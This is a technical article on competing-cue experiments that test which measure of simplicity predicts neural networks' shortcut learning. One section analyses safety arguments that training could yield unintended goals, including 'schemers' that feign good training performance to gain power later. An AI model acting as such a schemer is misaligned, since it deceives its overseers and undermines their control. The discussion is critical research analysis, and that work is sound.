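# Designing competing-cue experiments that separate rival measures of simplicity

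## What competing-cue experiments test and why most cannot tell simplicity measures apart

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs using many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the program's labels match those in a set of examples. Often, more than one property of the input is enough to produce the right labels. Photographs of ducks usually have water in them, so a network can do well on the label "duck" by detecting the water. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy property that happens to go with the label. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest of several properties that fit the examples. But researchers measure simplicity in at least four ways, which can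 rank the same properties differently.

A competing-cue experiment is the natural way to find out which measure of simplicity predicts the outcome. A cue here is any function of the input that predicts the training label, such as an object's colour. The experimenter trains a network on data where two or more cues agree with the label, then tests it on inputs where the cues disagree.

### Two cues in five bits

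In one example, each input has five bits. The first three bits carry a majority cue, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1. The last two carry a parity cue, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). The two cues agree on 16 of the 32 possible inputs, and those 16, labelled with the shared value, make up the training set.

| Input | Majority of the first three bits | XOR of the last two bits | Use |
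|---|---|---|---|
| 110 01 | 1 | 1 | training, label 1 |
| 010 11 | 0 | 0 | training, label 0 |
| 110 11 | 1 | 0 | conflict input |
| 001 10 | 0 | 1 | conflict input |

The remaining 16 are conflict inputs, meaning test inputs for which the two cues indicate different labels. None of them appear in the training data.

The predictivity of a cue is how often it matches the label in the training data. Here it is 1 for both cues, so a network that computes only the majority makes no training errors, and neither does one that computes only the XOR. The training set omits 16 inputs, each of which could get either label, so 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 different functions fit the data perfectly. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), a study of conflicts between cues inside a text document, points out that when two rules agree on the training data, the training objective cannot select between them. The network's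 behavior on the conflict inputs must depend on something else, such as its architecture, its random starting weights or the path that training takes.

This is also why experimenters build such data by hand. The training text of a language model already in use is fixed and mostly hidden, and ordinary documents rarely put the candidate cues in conflict. *Shortcut Before Circuit* concludes that a preference observed in such a model may only reflect whichever cue happened to coincide with the right answer in the training text.

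The choice score is the share of conflict inputs that the trained network labels according to a given cue. A majority score of 1 means the network gave every conflict input the majority's label, and a score of 0 means it gave every one the XOR's label. With two cues and two labels, the cues' scores add up to 1.

A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a network can produce it by using both cues or neither. One network that uses both outputs 1 whenever either cue equals 1. It makes no training errors, and on the conflict inputs it always outputs 1, which agrees with the majority on eight of them and with the XOR on the other eight. Another network might memorize the 16 training inputs and label everything else arbitrarily. It also scores about 0.5, but it uses neither cue. The experimenter can distinguish the two by holding back some inputs on which the cues agree, since the first network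 labels these correctly and the second is at chance. Five bits are too few for this test, because training uses every input on which the cues agree. An average over repeated runs can also mislead. If half the runs score 1 and half score 0, the mean is 0.5 even though no single network scored 0.5.

With more than two labels, a network can give a conflict input a label that matches neither cue. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore reports two rates for images that pair an object with a clashing texture: the share labelled by the object and the share labelled by the texture. The best-known test of shape against texture instead reports a ratio, the number of correct shape labels divided by the number of labels that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of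 Cue Conflict and Beyond* that this ratio is the same for a model with 80% shape accuracy and 20% texture accuracy as for one with 8% and 2%, although the second model gives 90% of images a label that matches neither cue.

A cue that the network ignores can also score above zero. Scimeca and colleagues compute each cue's accuracy over every combination of cue values, including those on which the cues agree. With three labels, a network that uses only colour still gets 1/3 for shape, because the two cues agree on a third of the combinations.

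Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used 32-bit inputs with a linear cue in one half and an XOR cue in the other. They found that networks could rely on the easier cue even when it matched the label less often. Because ease and predictivity trade off, an experiment meant to isolate simplicity should give both cues the same predictivity.

### Four measures, one prediction

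Four measures of simplicity matter here. A cue's linearity is whether, or how accurately, it can be computed by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the raw inputs. Its decodability is how easily a small added classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the network's activations (the numbers that the layers compute for a given input). Its description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated language. Its average sensitivity is the average number of input bits, over random inputs, that would change the cue's value if flipped one at a time.

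Each measure gives a hypothesis about which of two equally predictive cues training settles on: the more linear, the more decodable, the shorter, or the less sensitive.

A majority score of 1 in the five-bit experiment would not show whether linearity or average sensitivity explains the result, because both measures rank the majority as simpler than XOR. A weighted sum can compute the majority but not XOR, and the majority of three bits has an average sensitivity of 1.5, against 2 for XOR.

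This is a confound, and a little arithmetic shows how complete it is. For two hypotheses H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub> and a result R, Bayes' rule gives

odds after R = odds before R × P(R | H<sub>1</sub>) / P(R | H<sub>2</sub>).

If both hypotheses gave R the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds between them don't change, however many times the experiment is repeated. The result still counts against the idea that simplicity has no effect on training, because then the majority would win only about half the time. So a pair of cues that all four measures rank the same way can provide good evidence of a simplicity bias, but no evidence about which measure describes it.

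The standard case pits colour against shape. On a plain black background, a weighted sum of the pixel values can tell a red object from a blue one wherever it is, but weighted sums do badly at telling squares from triangles when the shapes vary in position and size. Colour is also easier to decode from an untrained network, and it plausibly has a shorter description. Colour probably ranks as simpler by sensitivity too, because every pixel of the object carries the colour, whereas the shape depends on the pixels along the edge. This last ranking is a guess based on how images work, not a measurement.

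Two teams found that networks prefer colour to shape, but explained it differently. Hermann and Lampinen attributed the preference to decodability, because colour was already easier to decode than shape before training. Scimeca and colleagues attributed it to description length, which they estimated from the number of weights a network needs to memorise each cue. Both explanations fit both results. Neither team was trying to separate the measures, and the colour result does not support one over the other. Adding cues helps only if the measures rank some of them differently. Scimeca and colleagues compared four cues and found that the order of preference matched the order of complexity, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a match on a single pair. This would still favour description length over a rival measure only if the rival gave a different order for the four cues.

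Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews seven definitions of a simple cue from earlier work and finds no consensus among them. Paren still expects them to be highly correlated in practice, "outside of carefully constructed functions", because each reflects in some way how much information it takes to describe the cue. That seems plausible, although Paren does not test it. If it is right, naturally occurring cues are unlikely to separate the measures, and experiments will need carefully constructed functions. Paren's own cues do not separate the measures either. They are parities on separate blocks of bits, made harder by lengthening the block, which raises a parity's average sensitivity and its description length together.

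An experiment that separates simplicity measures needs a dissociating pair, meaning two cues that at least two measures rank in opposite order. The hypotheses based on those measures then predict different choices, so the choice score can support one over the other.

### Why arguments about learned goals need a stated measure

The question also matters outside machine-learning theory because some arguments about the safety of advanced AI rest on simplicity. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its designers rewarded. Their toy example is effectively a competing-cue experiment. An agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something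 red" earn the same reward. The agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect training to produce the wrong objective. Many objectives fit the training data, so some unintended one probably has a shorter description than the intended one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a later version of this argument about "schemers", systems that perform well in training as a means of gaining power later. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate such behaviour, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple goal.

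With the steps written out, the argument looks like this:

1. The training data fit several goals equally well, the intended goal among them.
2. Among functions that fit equally well, training tends to settle on the one that is simpler by measure M. (This is the premise that competing-cue experiments can test.)
3. By the same measure M, some unintended goal is simpler than the intended one.
4. What holds for cues in small classifiers also holds for goals in capable agents.

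The conclusion is that training tends to produce an unintended goal. The fourth premise is needed only if the second is supported with competing-cue experiments, but most of the direct evidence for the second comes from those experiments.

The argument is weakest at M, which has to stand for the same thing in both places. Suppose experiments established that training favours the more decodable cue, while the case for simple unintended goals was about description length. The conclusion would not follow, even though both parts of the argument used the word "simple". Carlsmith calls discussions of the topic "problematically vague" about what the word means and separates several senses. One is the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm as ordinary code. Another is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. A third, which Carlsmith labels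 trivial, equates "simpler" with "more probable before training", which makes the second premise true by definition, so no experiment could bear on it. "Availability", a term Paren takes from earlier work for how easily a network extracts and uses a cue, can also become circular. If an experimenter infers availability from which cue wins, it cannot explain why that cue won. A useful measure therefore has to assign its values before the cues compete.

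The ranking of two goals can depend on the measure. Carlsmith imagines, as a toy case, that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed model of the world, but notes that people probably find "threat" a simple concept and hydrogen not. In a language built on physics, hydrogen would presumably be the simpler of the two. Rankings can also change when computing time, which is not one of the four measures, is taken into account. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour systems that do their own search and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. Carlsmith likewise concludes that schemers probably have simpler goals but must do extra reasoning about their schemes.

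The size of a simpler goal's advantage also depends on the measure of simplicity. Carlsmith estimates that if a network holds 2<sup>50</sup> concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to point to any one of them. At one weight per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 weights, or one in twenty billion in a network with a trillion weights. He offers this as a rough intuition and expects the details to be messy. The estimate applies only to measures that count weights. Decodability or sensitivity would need a different calculation, which might give a larger advantage.

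The fourth premise is as doubtful as the others. A classifier uses a cue to label one input at a time, whereas an agent's goal guides long sequences of actions, some in situations unlike any in training. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the one it computes with internally, and a test on conflict inputs measures only behaviour.

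Earlier work had found that reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward, appeared to pursue a goal object's colour over its shape in a maze game. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game and evaluated them on over 10 million episodes. They traced the behaviour to agents detecting the goal object through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference. Linearity, description length and sensitivity are much the same for a red, green or blue channel, so none of these measures could have predicted which channel an agent would use.

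## Linearity and decodability, and where they come apart

A cue's linearity depends only on the cue and on how the experimenter encodes the inputs. Its decodability also depends on the architecture, random starting weights and any previous training of the network being probed.

### Linearity

A linear threshold rule multiplies each input value x<sub>i</sub> by a weight w<sub>i</sub>, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold b. A cue's linearity is the highest share of inputs on which any such rule matches the cue. A cue that equals a single bit has a linearity of 100%. So does a majority cue, because a rule can match it with every weight set to 1 and b set to half the number of bits. A signed majority cue, which inverts some of the bits before taking the majority, also has a linearity of 100%, because the inverted bits can take a weight of −1 with an adjusted threshold.

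XOR of two bits is the simplest cue with linearity below 100%. Neither bit correlates with it, because XOR is 0 and 1 equally often whichever value that bit takes. A threshold rule can still beat chance. With both weights at 1 and b at 0.5, the rule outputs 1 unless both bits are 0, which is right for 00, 01 and 10 and wrong for 11. A rule that got all four right would need w<sub>1</sub> > b and w<sub>2</sub> > b to output 1 for 10 and 01, and b ≥ 0 to output 0 for 00. But then w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > 2b ≥ b, so it would also output 1 for 11. The linearity of XOR is therefore 75%.

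Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a linear classifier, does not find this rule. It minimises the average of −log of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. On the four XOR inputs, that average is lowest when both weights are zero and every output is 50%. XOR therefore scores 75% if linearity means the accuracy of the best threshold rule and 50% if it means the accuracy of a fitted logistic regression, so experimenters have to state which measure they use.

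Two other quantities are often called linearity. The first is the degree of the polynomial that equals the cue on inputs of 0 and 1. XOR is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, which has degree 2. The majority of three bits is x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>, which has degree 3. By degree, majority is more complex than XOR, although a threshold rule computes majority perfectly. The second is the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, meaning how many flat cuts it takes to separate the inputs where the cue is 1 from those where it is 0.

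| Cue | Best threshold rule | Polynomial degree | Flat cuts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three bits | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 75% | 2 | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| Parity of four bits | 68.75% | 4 | 4 |

The best threshold rule for four-bit parity outputs 1 when at most one bit is 1, which is right on 11 of the 16 inputs. Threshold accuracy is a coarse measure among nonlinear cues, since two-bit and three-bit parity have the same score in the table.

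Whether a cue is linear depends on how its bits are encoded. Suppose the experimenter replaces the two bits of XOR with four inputs, one for each pattern (00, 01, 10, 11), and sets the input for the current pattern to 1 and the others to 0. A linear function with weights 0, 1, 1 and 0 then computes XOR. The same kind of encoding makes any function of a small block of bits linear in the new inputs.

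Linearity also depends on which inputs the experimenter counts. On the 16 training inputs of the five-bit experiment in the previous section, XOR always equals the majority of the first three bits, so a threshold rule on those three bits matches XOR with 100% accuracy. It is sensible to measure both linearity and decodability on a dataset where the rival cue takes random values.

### Four versions of decodability

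The most direct way to test decodability is to train a linear probe on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen fitted a single linear layer to the upper-layer activations of two randomly initialised image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to predict the colour, shape or texture of the object in the image. The probe decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, compared with 14.3% accuracy for guessing. Shape was more decodable than texture in both networks.

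Decoding accuracy varies a good deal between networks, even when the images, and so the linearity of the cues, are the same. Using images of a large letter built out of copies of a small one, Hermann and Lampinen decoded each letter with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% from ResNet-50, where chance was 4.3%. Accuracy also fell from layer to layer in the fully connected part of AlexNet. Anyone claiming that one cue is more decodable than another therefore needs to name the architecture and layer, or show that the ranking holds across several.

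Researchers can also probe a network that has already had some training, but they have to do so before the cues compete. Otherwise, the probe partly measures which cue the network came to rely on. Hermann and Lampinen found that training a network on one property made that property easier to decode and usually made the others harder to decode. When colour and shape both predicted the label, shape became less decodable from some layers of AlexNet than it was before training.

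Accuracy can also hide how much work a probe has to do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting bits instead. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the network's activations for every example, but only Alice has the labels. Alice sends Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version, she sends a first small block with no help from a probe, at log<sub>2</sub> K bits per label for K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next, larger block, and so on. With blocks ending at examples t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, …, t<sub>S</sub>, the total is

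L = t<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(labels t<sub>i</sub> + 1 to t<sub>i+1</sub>),

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the probe trained on the first t<sub>i</sub> examples gives to the correct labels.

If a probe learns a yes/no cue from the first 10 of 1,000 examples and from then on gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, encoding the labels takes 10 bits plus 990 × 0.0145, or about 24 bits. If the probe is at chance until it has 500 examples and then predicts equally well, encoding the labels takes about 507 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

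Voita and Titov's alternative, the variational version, counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and adds the bits needed to encode the labels that the probe does not predict perfectly. The two versions agreed in their experiments, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes them as the two standard methods for neural networks. Despite its name, the method measures decodability rather than a cue's description length in the sense of the four measures. The bits describe labels to someone who already has the activations, so the total changes whenever the network changes.

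The fourth version, V-information, measures how much a restricted class of predictors, V, can learn about a cue from the input. It is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can reach without the input, minus the lowest that one can reach with it. The restriction matters for XOR. The two input bits determine XOR, so the ordinary mutual information between them and XOR is 1 bit. If V contains only logistic regressions, the V-information is 0, because the best one outputs 50% with or without the input. If a network layer supplies the product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> as an extra value, the V-information at that layer rises to 1 bit.

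Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, scored the complexity of 10,000 features of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet as 1 minus the average V-information of linear probes across the layers. With V-information scaled to run from 0 to 1, a feature available at every layer scores 0, and one that appears only at the last of ten layers scores 0.9. Sky, sea and watermark detectors scored low, and whisker and insect-leg detectors scored highest. Features with higher scores tended to become decodable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

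Fel and colleagues found that the simpler features contributed more to the network's decisions by the end of training, but not after the first pass through the data. This is weak evidence for a preference for decodable cues, because they measured importance as a feature's average contribution to the output without holding predictivity fixed. A whisker detector may contribute less on average simply because few photographs contain whiskers. They also found that the most important 1% of features became simpler during training, so the association may arise partly because important features become easier to decode.

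### Where the two measures disagree

If a probe is trained on unlimited labelled examples, using the raw inputs instead of a network's activations, decodability is the same as linearity, apart from the question of how to fit the weights. The two measures can give different results when the activations differ from the inputs or when there are few examples.

Four-bit parity is a cue that is nonlinear in the input but easy to decode from a network. No threshold rule on the raw bits exceeds 68.75% accuracy. But a standard classifier ends with a linear layer, so if it has learned to output the parity correctly, its output weights already serve as a linear probe that decodes parity from the last hidden layer. Fel and colleagues' insect legs are a more natural example, since linear probes could decode the most complex features only at the end of the network. However, Fel and colleagues extracted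 the features as directions in the second-to-last layer, so a linear probe was nearly certain to find them there.

Conversely, a cue can be perfectly linear but hard to learn from a small sample. For example, if each input is 101 random bits, a cue equal to the first bit and a cue equal to the majority of all 101 both have a linearity of 100%. After 12 labelled examples, the chance that any of the other 100 bits has matched the first cue every time is about 2%, so a probe can nearly always identify the right bit. Each single bit matches the majority only about 54% of the time. With 100 examples, the estimate of that percentage has a standard error of 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point signal. A probe that weights each bit by how often it agreed with the cue would reach roughly 71% accuracy on new inputs (using a normal approximation). A better probe would be somewhat more accurate,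 but it would still need many more examples for the majority than for the single bit. This difference affects code length but not accuracy with unlimited data.

The closest published evidence comes from language. Voita and Titov probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun or verb, and compared this with a control task in which each distinct word had a randomly chosen tag. On the word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags had a longer code length, taking 267 kilobits to transmit against 163 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise a tag for each word. Code length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten probe configurations, whereas accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight. The probes had hidden layers, so the result shows that a readable property can be hard to learn, but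 not that a linearly readable one can be.

### Two cues learned equally well

A network can compute two cues equally well and still represent them very unequally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on inputs of 32 random bits to produce two outputs at once. The easy output was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. Each output had its own label, so the cues did not compete. After training, the networks got both outputs right on every held-out input.

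Lampinen and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from each cue's value, and measured the share of the variance each cue explained. A probe does the reverse, predicting the cue from the activations. The easy cue explained far more of the variance than the hard one, the parity. The easy cue's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the parity. When they kept only the two directions along which the activations varied most, the network still got the easy output right every time, but its accuracy on the hard output fell to chance. Recovering the parity took at least four directions.

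Two cues can have the same probe accuracy even when the network represents one much more strongly. Suppose one hidden unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy cue, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard cue. The easy cue explains 90% of the variance and the hard cue 10%, yet a linear probe gets 100% on both. Noise of a given size does more damage to the hard cue, and a probe with a penalty on large weights will underfit it because it needs a weight three times as large. Code length should therefore separate the two cues, though Lampinen and colleagues did not test this.

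The difference affects later training. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these activations to predict a label that both cues predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy cue once predictivity was high. How easily a network can use a cue apparently depends partly on the strength of the signal, which a probe at 100% accuracy doesn't measure.

Probes can also understate how much of a cue's computation a network has learned. Parity has many possible building blocks, such as the XOR of two of the bits, and a network might represent those without yet representing the parity. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by counting the variance explained by all patterns of the four bits. The gap remained large when the network had trained on both cues together, and disappeared only when it had learned the hard cue first. Fel and colleagues' score has a related weakness,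 because it assumes that every layer makes each feature as linearly decodable as it can. If a layer holds intermediate results instead, the score overstates the feature's complexity. They note that this assumption clearly fails early in training, which is when the score would be most useful in a competing-cue experiment.

Networks do not always favour easy cues. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, some networks trained with the Adam optimizer slightly favoured the hard cue. ResNets trained on images of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Experimenters cannot infer the ranking of the cues from how they look and have to measure it in the network they will train.

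### Changing decodability without changing the cue

An experimenter can test whether decodability matters in its own right by changing it without changing the cue. One way is to scale the inputs, for example by giving the bits of one block the values 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 1. The cue is still the same function of the bits, with the same description length and average sensitivity to bit flips. Its linearity is also the same, because dividing the block's weights by 4 compensates for the scaling. But the block now drives the hidden layer of an untrained network more strongly.

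Scaling a block of inputs also changes how fast the network learns from it. A training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, and that change affects the output in proportion to the same value, so doubling the values makes the block's contribution grow about four times as fast. In very wide networks, the error along each of a set of independent patterns shrinks as e<sup>−ηλt</sup>, where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ depends on the pattern. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this result to explain shortcut learning. If one cue's λ is four times the other's, the second cue still has 32% of its error left when the first has 1%.

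Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested scaling directly by embedding two cues at different scales in 100 input values. When both cues matched the label 90% of the time, the networks preferred the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the larger-scale cue even if it was less predictive. Only the ratio of the two scales mattered. Deeper networks were more biased toward the larger-scale cue. For wide two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), they also proved, under several approximations, that the network always favours the larger-scale cue when both cues are equally predictive.

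Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were relatively unbiased, but that result probably does not carry over to perfectly predictive cues. When each cue is right 90% of the time, a linear classifier has a single best way to combine them, and rescaling an input only rescales its weight. When both are always right, many combinations fit. If a linear model starts with zero weights, and one cue has the values ±2 while the other has ±1, training moves the weights in the ratio 2 to 1. The larger cue then contributes four times as much to the output and decides the output whenever the cues conflict. Even with imperfect cues, the lack of bias may depend on the data. Hermann and colleagues' proofs assume that examples lie in tight clusters, whereas Lim and colleagues allow them to scatter. In Lim and colleagues' formula for a fully trained linear network, with two equally common clusters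 and a scatter variance of 0.5, a cluster centre at distance 1 gets an output of 0.5 where the target is 1, and one at distance 3 gets 0.9.

Hermann and colleagues measured which cue the networks relied on but did not run probes, so an experimenter who scales a block still has to check that its decodability has changed. They also varied "nesting", in which a cue passes through random nonlinear layers before it reaches the network. Nesting makes the cue harder to extract but also nonlinear in the input, so it cannot separate linearity from decodability.

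The other way is to pretrain the network on the cue it would normally neglect. The experimenter first trains it to output, for example, the parity of one block while the other block is random, and then trains it on data where both cues predict the label. The inputs are unchanged, but the parity can now be decoded linearly from the last hidden layer. The network should still settle on the majority if it prefers cues that are linear in the inputs, but it may switch to the parity if it prefers cues that are easy to decode from its hidden layer.

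The switch is a fair prediction only if pretraining reverses the ranking, and it may not. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, learning the parity first narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the single bit still explained more unless the analysis counted all the patterns of the four parity bits. Pretraining on one cue can also make the other harder to decode, as Hermann and Lampinen found with colour, shape and texture, so both cues need probing after pretraining and before the competition starts.

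Either manipulation could change which cue the model uses for reasons other than decodability. Scaling directly changes the speed of learning, and pretraining leaves the weights close to a solution that uses the pretrained cue. Because these side effects differ, a switch under both manipulations would be stronger evidence that decodability matters than a switch under only one.

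## Description length and the choice of language it depends on

A cue's description length depends on the language used to describe it. For small cues, changing the language can reverse their ranking, so an experimenter has to choose the language before training any networks.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. To apply this to a cue, an experimenter writes out the cue's truth table, which lists its value on each input, with the inputs in numerical order. The truth table for XOR of two bits is 0110. A cue on 25 bits has a truth table of 33,554,432 bits, but a short program can print it if the cue follows a simple rule.

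No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. It would contain only the first program, a short loop and the number one million, so it might be 10,000 bits long. Yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, a contradiction. (If the first program were longer than a million bits, a larger number would give the same contradiction.) Finding a short program for a cue sets an upper limit on the cue's complexity, but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists.

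The shortest program also depends on the programming language. Suppose language A can run programs written in language B by means of an interpreter that is c bits long. Attaching the interpreter turns any B program into an A program, so for every string x

K<sub>A</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>B</sub>(x) + c.

The same holds in the other direction with a different constant. If a string's complexity is millions of bits, a constant of a few thousand hardly matters. But cues in bit-string experiments often have descriptions of 5 to 30 bits, and any realistic interpreter is much longer.

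For example, suppose language A has a one-bit abbreviation for "parity of two positions" and needs 21 bits to define "signed majority", and language B has it the other way round. With 25 input bits, specifying the parity's two positions takes about 8 more bits, and listing the majority's signs takes 25. The parity is therefore simpler in A, at about 9 bits against 46, but the signed majority is simpler in B, at 26 bits against about 29.

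### Code lengths within families of cues

For experiments, it is more practical to choose a few families of cues and count the members of each. If a family has M members, log<sub>2</sub> M bits are enough to pick out one of them.

There are 300 ways to choose two positions out of 25, so a parity of two unspecified positions takes log<sub>2</sub> 300, or about 8.2 bits. A signed majority takes 25 bits, one for each position, to say whether to invert it. A balanced lookup table lists the cue's value for each of the 16 patterns of four chosen bits, with eight 1s and eight 0s. Choosing the four positions takes log<sub>2</sub> 12,650 bits and choosing the eight patterns takes log<sub>2</sub> 12,870, which comes to about 27.3 bits. (Of the 12,870 tables, 252 ignore at least one of their four positions. These have shorter descriptions, so the experimenter should discard them.)

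| Cue | What the code specifies | 25 bits | 101 bits | 401 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all bits | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit | its position | 4.6 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Parity of two bits | two positions | 8.2 | 12.3 | 16.3 |
| Signed majority | one sign per bit | 25 | 101 | 401 |
| Balanced table on four bits | positions and table | 27.3 | 35.6 | 43.6 |

These figures leave out the bits needed to name the family. If the language numbers the five families, naming any of them takes log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.3 bits, so the ranking stays the same. In a general-purpose language, some families take more bits to define than others. On 25-bit inputs, the signed majority becomes the shorter cue if the parity family takes at least 17 more bits to define than the signed majority family. Seventeen bits is about two characters of ordinary source code.

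Longer blocks solve this problem, because the definition of a family doesn't grow with the block. The gap between the signed majority and the parity is 17 bits for a block of 25, 89 bits for 101 and 385 bits for 401. The gap between the lookup table and the parity grows much more slowly, from 19 to 27 bits over the same range, because a longer block adds only to the bits needed to name positions. The signed majority is slightly shorter than the lookup table for a block of 27 bits and slightly longer for a block of 29.

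Fixing the language first and then drawing the signs at random gives a stronger guarantee. There are 2<sup>401</sup> signed majorities on 401 bits but fewer than 2<sup>391</sup> programs shorter than 391 bits, so in any language fewer than one signed majority in a thousand has a description that short. The parity is therefore almost certain to have a shorter description than the drawn majority in every language that can define "XOR of two given positions" in less than about 370 bits, or 46 characters. On 101 bits, the definition must fit in about nine characters. The plain majority has no such minimum description length, because it is a single function and could have a one-bit name in some language.

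Code lengths also show why the two cues need the same predictivity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as a search for the rule that minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The description has a fixed length, while the corrections grow with the number of examples. If both cues always match the label, no corrections are needed and only the length of the rule matters. Suppose instead that the signed majority on 25 bits always matches the label and the parity matches it 90% of the time. Correcting the parity takes 0.47 bits per label, which cancels the 17 bits saved by its shorter description after about 36 examples.

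### Compressing the truth table

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which finds repetition in a string. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. The estimate is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log<sub>2</sub> of the string's length. Truth tables for seven-bit cues are 128 bits long, so each word adds 7 bits. The string 0101… splits into "0", "1" and a third word that repeats the pattern to the end, so its estimate is 21 bits.

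Here are the estimates for four cues on seven bits, next to the code lengths within families:

| Cue | Words | Lempel-Ziv estimate | Code within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit | 3 | 21 | 2.8 |
| Fourth bit | 4 | 28 | 2.8 |
| XOR of the last two bits | 4 | 28 | 4.4 |
| Majority of all seven | 10 | 70 | 0 |

The two methods rank majority and XOR in opposite orders. Lempel-Ziv compression can copy earlier stretches of a string but cannot express counting, and majority's truth table repeats only in fragments. So the language constant can reverse the ranking of two functions, even between methods that researchers might use.

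The estimates also depend on the order in which the truth table lists the inputs, so "last bit" and "fourth bit" in the first two rows have different estimates even though they are the same kind of cue. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order is not a feature of the function, and consider its effect negligible for simple orderings. A fully connected network with random weights treats all input positions alike. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports that, among functions that equal 1 on half the inputs, the seven functions that such networks computed most often were the single-bit cues, 0101… and its versions with the inputs reordered.

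Lempel-Ziv compression also overestimates the complexity of strings such as the digits of π, which have no obvious repetition even though a short program can print them. It is too coarse for the 25-bit cues, because each word there adds 25 bits and the estimate moves in steps of 12.5 bits, too close to the 17-bit gap between the parity and the signed majority.

The main evidence that networks prefer functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity comes from networks with random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a small network's weights 100 million times and recorded which Boolean function of seven inputs each sample computed. The functions that came up often all had low complexity. But frequency also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures based on sensitivity. This is the same confound described in the first section, but it appears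 across a sample of random functions instead of in a pair of cues.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, propose that a function's probability is proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its complexity. If the code within families were the right language for K, the parity on 25 bits would be about 110,000 times as probable as the signed majority, and the signed majority about five times as probable as the lookup table. The proposal would then predict a nearly certain preference for the parity over the signed majority, but only a modest preference for the signed majority over the lookup table.

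The strength of the preference also depends on the network. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on half of the 128 inputs. When the initial weights were small, the most common learned function was usually simpler than the one that generated the labels. When the initial weights were eight times as large, the networks typically learned more complex functions. Each function's complexity was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

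### The size of the smallest network

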